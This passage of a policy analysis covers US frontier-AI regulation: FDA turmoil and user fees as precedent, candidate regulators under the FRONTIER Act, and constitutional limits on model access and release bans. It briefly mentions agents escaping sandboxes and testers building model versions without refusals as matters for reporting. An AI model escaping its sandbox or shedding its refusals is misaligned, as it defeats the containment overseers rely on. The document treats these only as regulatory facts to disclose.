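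### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

In late March 2025 the health department forced out Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center. Days later it began layoffs that cut about 3,500 positions. The department said the cuts would not affect inspectors or the people who review drugs, devices and food. But reviewers and inspectors rely on colleagues who arrange meetings, write policy and book travel, and the agency soon had to call some of these people back.

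That April, Sara Brenner, then the FDA's second-ranking official, told its vaccine staff to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The agency approved the vaccine the following month with new restrictions and follow-up requirements, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). The delay did not require repealing a law or formally refusing approval.

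In June 2025 the agency also announced Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers, which promise a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten or so. ABC News describes the program as speeding up drugs that the administration favored, under a small group of agency leaders that included Brenner. Democrats in Congress and outside lawyers questioned whether it met the FDA's own legal and scientific standards. The FDA responded that companies send in much of the material early, that senior reviewers from several offices meet to discuss each drug, and that the standard for approval hasn't changed. Faster reviews can benefit patients, but officials can also grant them as a favor.

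The FDA's leaders kept leaving. Richard Pazdur, a respected cancer specialist, became head of the drug center in November 2025 and announced his retirement about three weeks later. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned on May 12, 2026 (Inquisitr, *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner*, 2026), and Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had run the food program, took over temporarily. In August the president chose Heidi Overton, a White House aide, as permanent commissioner (WTOP, *Trump picks Dr. Heidi Overton, a top White House aide*, 2026), but he withdrew the nomination in November as Republican senators wavered. On November 30 the administration named Sara Brenner acting commissioner to replace Diamantas. Acting heads can usually serve for 210 days, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so the agency could have a succession of temporary leaders until the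 president's term ends, according to ABC News.

The FDA's drug center still approved 46 new drugs in 2025, compared with 50 the year before. The ban on selling unapproved drugs probably helped keep the agency working, but it did not prevent political appointees from delaying one product and hurrying others. An AI statute should therefore restrict favors as well as obstruction. If officials offer a faster review, they should publish the criteria and let any developer apply.

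### Who pays

Industry fees have recently covered nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a drug application with clinical data, plus an annual fee of roughly $440,000 for each approved prescription product.

Congress authorizes these drug fees for five years at a time, and the current authority expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with drug companies over its review targets and how it will use the money, then sends the agreement to Congress. The agency can spend the fees only on reviewing drugs and related safety work, and only after Congress releases them in an annual spending law. It also can't collect them unless Congress provides a minimum amount of ordinary funding, which stops legislators from simply replacing public money with industry money.

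During a government shutdown, the FDA can use fees it has already collected to keep reviewing applications, but it can't accept new applications that require a fee. The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, lasted 43 days. If an AI law banned release until a regulator had tested the model, a similar rule could delay launches by six weeks because of a budget dispute unrelated to AI.

Critics say the fees make the FDA treat drug companies as customers, especially because the companies help negotiate its targets. The agency's supporters answer that a company pays the same fee whether its drug succeeds or fails, and that the money comes from so many companies that none has much leverage. An AI regulator could also charge the same fee whatever the outcome, but it would depend on far fewer companies. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according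 to King. If the roughly five developers in the bill's top tier split that equally, each would pay $20 million. A company that only just qualified for the tier could afford this, because it would have revenue of about $1.7 billion a year and the fee would take a little over 1 percent of it. But the regulator would lose a fifth of this income if one company dropped out of the tier or merged with another.

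A fixed annual charge on all large frontier developers would be safer than a fee for each model, since the regulator would gain nothing by attracting more applications. Congress could also let the agency keep a reserve and spend it during a shutdown. The statute should set the amount of the agency's funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, which avoids annual budget fights, but its director has to request the money. In February 2025 an acting director who wanted the bureau to do less told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter.

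### Choosing an institution for AI

Congress could give the work to an existing body, create a new one, or license private firms:

| Candidate | Expertise | Pay | Main conflict of interest | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Already tests frontier models | Federal limits | Its department also promotes American AI exports | Commerce Secretary |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons, supercomputing | Contractors that run its laboratories can pay more | Works with AI companies on its own research | Energy Secretary |
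| NSA | Hacking, codebreaking, secure facilities | Mostly federal limits | May want to use the abilities it finds | Secretary of War |
| New commission | Would have to hire | Set by Congress | Few companies to regulate, so capture is easier | President, who can fire its members |
| Licensed verifiers | Can recruit from developers and insurers | Market rates | Their clients choose and pay them | Under Secretary, through licenses |

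CAISI has the most relevant experience. King would keep it as a measurement body and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. This is sensible, because testers who depend on companies' goodwill for some of their work may hesitate to punish those companies.

The NSA is a poor choice for the main regulator, although it knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. Its two jobs, protecting American systems and breaking into foreign ones, can conflict, and a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful for both. Outsiders would find it hard to check the agency's decisions. It also belongs to the department that labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk during their dispute in February. The NSA would be better as an adviser on cyber tests. The Energy Department could advise on nuclear risks, and its laboratories have the computers to run large evaluations.

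A new commission would have no old mission to distract it, but before *Slaughter* its main advantage was protection from the president. Without that protection, the main benefits would be public votes and written dissents, and the commission would take several years to staff and organize. Votes and dissents have some value, but probably not enough to justify the delay.

Pay would be a problem for any government agency that held the testing power. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, and an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that. Congress partly solved this problem for the FDA in 2016 by letting it pay outstanding scientists outside the normal scale, up to the president's salary of $400,000. An AI regulator would need at least as much freedom to set pay. It would also need a rule for recruits who own shares in their former employers.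 Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so the agency might have to keep some of its best recruits from working on the models they are most familiar with.

Private verifiers can pay staff whatever their clients will fund. King expects engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and people from government safety institutes to set up such firms and compete on quality. The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require verifiers to disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. They would have to prove their independence before getting a license, and would lose the license if a later change compromised it.

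These rules can't remove the verifiers' conflict of interest, because their clients are the developers they check. A verifier whose only clients were two of the top five developers, each paying the same amount, would lose half its income by offending one of them. King expects competition to drive out slow, incompetent or expensive verifiers, but it could drive out strict ones too. Congress could remove much of this conflict by having the regulator assign the verifiers and pay them from a charge on the developers.

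The bill also makes the official who licenses the verifiers very dependent on one politician. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security, and the clause that creates the post sets no term, qualifications or protection from removal. It also doesn't mention the Senate, so the Secretary could fill the post without a public hearing. But skipping the Senate would also prevent a confirmation fight from leaving the post empty, as has happened at the FDA.

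Because a department head makes the appointment, the Under Secretary is probably an inferior officer. Congress could therefore rely on *Perkins* to add a fixed term and let the Secretary remove the official only for a stated cause. The government would reply that someone who writes rules for a whole industry makes too much policy to qualify for this protection, and it might well win. But Congress would risk little by trying, since a court that rejected the protection would probably leave the rest of the law in force.

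ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that the government do the checking first, because no private market for it exists yet, and gradually hand the work to private verifiers if one develops. This seems better than the FRONTIER Act's approach of waiting for private verifiers. ARI also insists that penalties must not depend on "political whims". After *Slaughter*, no federal design can fully guarantee that, because the official who decides whether to seek a penalty will answer to the president.

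## Constitutional limits on compelled access and release bans

*Trump v. Slaughter* largely settled who controls a federal regulator. Other parts of the Constitution limit what the regulator can do to a company, and a developer whose launch was blocked would have good reason to invoke them. It could object to searches of its offices, limits on its speech, the loss of its trade secrets, the agency's claim to authority, and fines imposed without a jury. Some of these objections are much stronger than others, and some would gain the developer very little even if it won.

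### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho contractor turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for the contractor. The main exception covers "closely regulated" industries, whose owners have worked under detailed supervision for so long that they can't reasonably expect privacy from inspectors.

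The Court set out the current test in *New York v. Burger* (1987), after police searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant. As HuffPost (2015) summarizes it, the government needs a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The inspections must also be certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant.

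In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. By five votes to four, it struck down an ordinance that let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. A business must normally have a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision maker before it can be punished for refusing. The Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries, which Constitutional Law Reporter's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* lists as guns, liquor, mining and automobile junkyards. The majority held that hotels pose no comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

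Drug manufacturing isn't one of the four. A federal appeals court put it in the exception in 1981, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the FDA's power to inspect drug factories without a warrant. Lower courts have gone further, and not always consistently:

- The Ninth Circuit's *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021) treated California massage businesses as closely regulated.
- In a dispute over a Kansas dog kennel that had to admit inspectors within 30 minutes, the Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back for a decision on whether the business was closely regulated at all.
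- Another court rejected a cannabis inspection program because it gave officers too much discretion, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*.

The factors in the Kansas case, as the Animal Legal & Historical Center lists them, include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are, whether other jurisdictions have similar ones, and the threat to the public. The first would favor an AI developer, since nobody has ever inspected the industry this way, but the government would have a stronger argument on the last. It could also cite *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, in which the Court said that a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power should not escape inspection merely because its regulation is recent. After *Patel*, though, Congress would be unwise to count on the Court to recognize AI as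 a fifth industry open to warrantless inspection.

Losing this argument would not hinder a regulator much. Under *Barlow's*, inspectors can get a warrant without evidence that the company has broken the law. They need only show a judge that they chose the company under a neutral plan, such as a schedule that covers every frontier developer. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced.

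Officials would usually get access to a model by demanding records or a connection to it, much as an agency issues a subpoena, rather than by entering a building. Courts generally enforce subpoenas that are within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. A hearing before compliance would give a dishonest company time to delete evidence, but Congress could address that with a provision such as "A developer may ask a federal judge to modify a demand within three days. Until the judge rules, it shall preserve everything the demand covers, and no penalty applies." For unannounced visits, the act could require inspectors to get a warrant if the company refuses entry.

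A fixed schedule for searches would also answer the Pacific Legal Foundation's complaint that officials who can search at any time, for any reason, can use searches to harass political opponents. Officials would find it hard to single out one developer under such a schedule.

### Is a release ban a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If publishing a model counts as speech, courts would also start by presuming that a ban on releasing it is unconstitutional.

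The nearest precedents are about computer code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms export license. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that source code, the version people write and read, can be expression, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

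An appeals court relied on that qualification in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did when run. Mark and Scher cite similar results for nuclear reactor simulation software and for files used to make guns at home.

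Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write, read and argue about algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. Mark and Scher therefore compare weights to object code, which instructs a machine.

This argument is open to challenge because a video file is also a long string of numbers that no one reads, yet the First Amendment protects the film. A developer could say that weights deserve protection for what they produce, or for the choices that went into them. Özden (2026) makes the second argument in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, claiming that Anthropic's training method necessarily expresses values. Özden relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites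 whose message she rejected. The free speech group FIRE likens AI to the printing press and the camera in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026). By contrast, Thayer (2026) argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that recent Supreme Court decisions have considerably weakened such claims for chatbots.

The Supreme Court hasn't decided how the Constitution limits compelled access or release bans. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* presents Mark's analysis as a starting point and says the topic lies outside the supervising team's expertise. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume a high level of protection, which seems right, since a statute that could survive under that assumption would also survive if courts applied less protection.

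#### Which dangers can justify a ban

Courts are much more lenient toward a law that regulates speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Such a law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial link between the rule and an important public interest. A law that regulates speech because of what it communicates usually faces strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

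A ban on a model that can break into computers by itself should get the easier test, because the government objects to what the model does. A ban on a model that helps people make biological weapons is a harder case, because the danger comes partly from the instructions the model writes, and instructions are text. But the government might pass even the strict test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid a group to teach designated terrorist organizations how to use international law and resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher compare that case to one about a model that makes it easier for dangerous people to get biological weapons, but they think more abstract fears of losing control of AI might not persuade some judges.

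The British institute also tests how far a model can manipulate its users' beliefs. This is worth measuring, but it would be a bad reason to block a release in the United States, because officials would have to decide which beliefs a chatbot may encourage. A court would very likely strike down such a provision.

#### Where drug law is a bad guide

Some speech licenses are lawful. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said such a system needed three safeguards: the censor must prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. Mark and Scher add that the standards for approval must be clear, and they expect an AI approval rule with these safeguards to survive a constitutional challenge.

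Section 505 of the drug act has nearly the opposite design. The company carries the burden of proof, and the drug stays off the market unless the FDA approves it. If model weights are speech, an AI law that copied this design exactly would be highly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A law based on the 1938 version, which allowed a drug to be sold if the FDA did not act, would be much easier to defend.

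The Supreme Court does not always require all of the *Freedman* safeguards. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion required a prompt decision and prompt access to a court but did not require the city to prove its case. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in parks, the Court did not require the *Freedman* procedures for a content-neutral rule, though it still required adequate standards and effective judicial review. An AI regulator might therefore need fewer safeguards than *Freedman* requires. But under any version of the doctrine, an official would have little room to block publication indefinitely by not responding.

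This creates a difficulty for open-weight models, because the best reason for banning a model's release until it is approved is that nobody can undo the release. Congress could keep that ban for a short fixed period and then require the regulator to go to court: "If the regulator has not reported within 30 days, it may ask a judge to extend the ban on publishing the weights. It must show a substantial likelihood of serious assistance with a named danger." After that period, an unfinished test would delay publication only if officials could present some evidence of danger.

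The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders have a similar weakness, so a developer would have a credible constitutional argument against them. Requiring a judge's approval to continue an order past 14 days would answer most of that argument.

### Forcing a company to describe its own risks

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts use three tests for compelled disclosure. Strict scrutiny is the default. Courts apply an intermediate test to commercial speech, and may apply a lenient one, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, to "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. Judges disagree about when the lenient test applies, and some would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

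The first significant AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law for now, reasoning that the summaries help customers compare models and so count as commercial speech. But he applied the intermediate test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute argued in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief that the public needs this information.

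The same court has since ruled on California's climate laws, in a decision useful to anyone drafting an AI bill. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes the split panel's preliminary ruling of November 9. California can probably require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and energy use, because the figures are factual and matter to investors. It probably can't make them report the emissions of suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their own financial risk from climate change. The majority thought those assessments forced companies to answer a speculative and contested policy question.

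By that reasoning, a government could probably make a developer report how much computing power it used, what score its model got on a test and when an agent escaped from its sandbox. The public assessment of "catastrophic risk" that California's SB 53 requires looks more like the climate risk reports. If a company had to publish its own weighing of benefits against catastrophic risks under the FRONTIER Act, that requirement would be even harder to defend.

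Sending the assessment privately to officials would help only somewhat. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies write reports on risks to children, even though the reports went to the state, not the public. A safer law would demand the raw material and let the government's own testers write the assessment, because handing over an existing log involves very little speech by the company.

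*Compute Monitoring*, an article in Harvard's law and technology journal, similarly concludes that requiring companies to report routine data on computing power is probably constitutional, but that requiring subjective or burdensome reports may not be. It also concludes that making companies write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech. A regulator that ordered a developer to build a version of its model without refusals could face the same objection, and Özden's argument would strengthen it. The draft access clause set out earlier reduces this risk because it lets the developer instead give testers the means to make that version.

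### Trade secrets and compensation

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety data for its pesticides and had to give this data to the EPA before selling them. The agency could then use the data to assess rivals' products and could publish some of it.

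The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that the outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each item:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could using or disclosing it be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for designated trade secrets | Yes |
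| After September 30, 1978 | Limited protection, which the company knew about | No |

Monsanto had no claim over the most recent data because it had accepted the terms in return for permission to sell. It could sue for compensation afterward over the older data, but it couldn't stop the program.

An AI developer would reply with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for part of the crop. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about a license to sell dangerous pesticides. A great deal therefore depends on whether courts would see a frontier model as a dangerous product, like a pesticide, or an ordinary one, like raisins. Proof that some models can help people make weapons would favor the government, and a statute limited to the most capable models would be easier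 to defend than one that covered ordinary software.

Confidential inspection of weights probably isn't a taking, because the company keeps its model and its rivals don't get it. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a decision otherwise very protective of property, the Supreme Court said that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. Publication is different, because a trade secret is worthless once everyone knows it. In 2002 an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, so a court can strike down a disclosure law instead of only ordering the state to pay compensation.

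xAI also made a takings claim against AB 2013. The judge found it unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), which leaves room for a company that describes its secrets and their value in more detail.

Officials should have no power to publish weights or give them to another company, since the government could owe billions of dollars in compensation for a leading model. The act should also state what happens if someone steals the weights from a government server. A court might well say that an accidental leak isn't a taking "for public use", which could leave the developer without compensation. Congress could promise to compensate developers for such leaks, which would give the agency a strong reason to examine models on the developer's own equipment.

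### Why the power has to be explicit

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for federal observers on their boats when the statute didn't clearly say so. Judges now decide independently what a statute means.

If an AI testing act requires "access" but doesn't mention weights, computing power or who pays for a verifier, a developer will likewise argue that the agency invented those obligations. Congress can still leave decisions to the agency, but it must do so explicitly, for instance by authorizing the regulator to define "substantial change" within stated limits.

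Under the major questions doctrine, courts also want clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance, especially one it has just found in an old law. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that approval rules for AI would trigger the doctrine. They argue that the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand test reports, is a poor basis for blocking a model because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense. The federal standards institute, which houses CAISI, has no power to enforce its standards.

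On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, which had raised more than $200 billion. He had imposed them under a 1977 emergency law that let him "regulate" imports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the power to regulate imports did not include the power to tax them. None of the law's eight other verbs, which included "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", covered tariffs either.

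Only three of the six justices who ruled against the tariffs relied on the major questions doctrine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for those three that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Ronald Levin, a law professor, concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

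The disagreement hardly matters to someone drafting a new law, because explicit wording satisfies both groups. The act should separately authorize testing, access to weights, limits on internal deployment and bans on release. It should also expressly authorize any annual charge on developers, since the Court stressed that Congress grants the power to tax separately. The ruling is more useful to a developer challenging the use of an older statute. Anthropic could have cited it against the June export controls, though export law mentions software and technology much more directly than the emergency law mentioned tariffs.

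A developer might argue that Congress gave away too much of its power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a fund for which the FCC sets telephone companies' contributions. A private company helped calculate the amounts, but the FCC remained in charge. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers should be safe from this challenge for the same reason, because they report to officials who make the decisions. A law that let a verifier block a model by itself would be much riskier.

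### Fines and juries

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud through its own judges. Fines are punishment, and the Seventh Amendment gives the defendant a right to a jury in cases that resemble traditional lawsuits. A duty to show a model to the government has no obvious counterpart in traditional law, so an agency might be able to fine a developer without a jury for violating it. An older workplace safety case supports that view, but after *Jarkesy* it is too unreliable a basis for an enforcement system.

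The Supreme Court has since upheld a legally safer way to impose fines. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered four telephone companies to pay about $196 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies argued that this violated *Jarkesy*, but they lost 8–1 on June 4, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. These orders aren't binding. If a company declines to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury considers the facts afresh. Meanwhile, no interest accrues, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the company.

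Congress could copy this almost word for word. A jury would also be well suited to deciding whether a developer withheld a test log, though perhaps less so to deciding whether a model was dangerous. But a company could launch a model, ignore the order and not face a jury until the model was obsolete. The act therefore also needs to let judges order the company to hand over the evidence or stop the release. Judges can do this without a jury because such an order prevents a violation rather than punishing one.

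The FCC's design also lets the Justice Department drop the case. The Congressional Research Service suggests letting an agency bring its own suits. After *Slaughter*, the president would control that agency's leaders too, so allowing state attorneys general to seek the same penalties would probably protect enforcement better.

### Which challenges could defeat a statute

| Rank | Challenge | What the developer could win | Risk to a carefully written act |
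|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release ban is a prior restraint | An end to the power to block models | Moderate for open weights, lower for hacking by closed models |
| 2 | The agency lacks clear authority | An end to whatever the act failed to mention | Low, but very high if officials rely on an old law |
| 3 | Risk reports are compelled speech | An end to required opinions and predictions | Low if the act asks for facts and existing records |
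| 4 | Inspections are unreasonable searches | A warrant or hearing before an inspection | Low |
| 5 | Fines need a jury | A trial before it pays | Low |
| 6 | Access takes trade secrets | Usually money | Low unless officials disclose the secrets |

The speech challenge is the only one that could defeat the central power of an approval law and that better drafting might not fix. A lack of clear authority can be just as damaging, but Congress can prevent that problem by stating the authority explicitly in the law. The other four challenges mostly affect procedure, cost and the kind of information a developer must supply.

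This ranking favors compulsory testing over compulsory approval. A court that regarded weights as speech could still let officials examine them, just as the government can inspect a newspaper's printing plant for fire hazards. Congress should therefore put the access duty and the release ban in separate sections, and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other. Otherwise a ruling against one could endanger the other, as has happened with California's climate law. The Ninth Circuit objected only to the required reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions, but left a lower court to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without them. WilmerHale warns that companies' reports on their own emissions could be struck down too.
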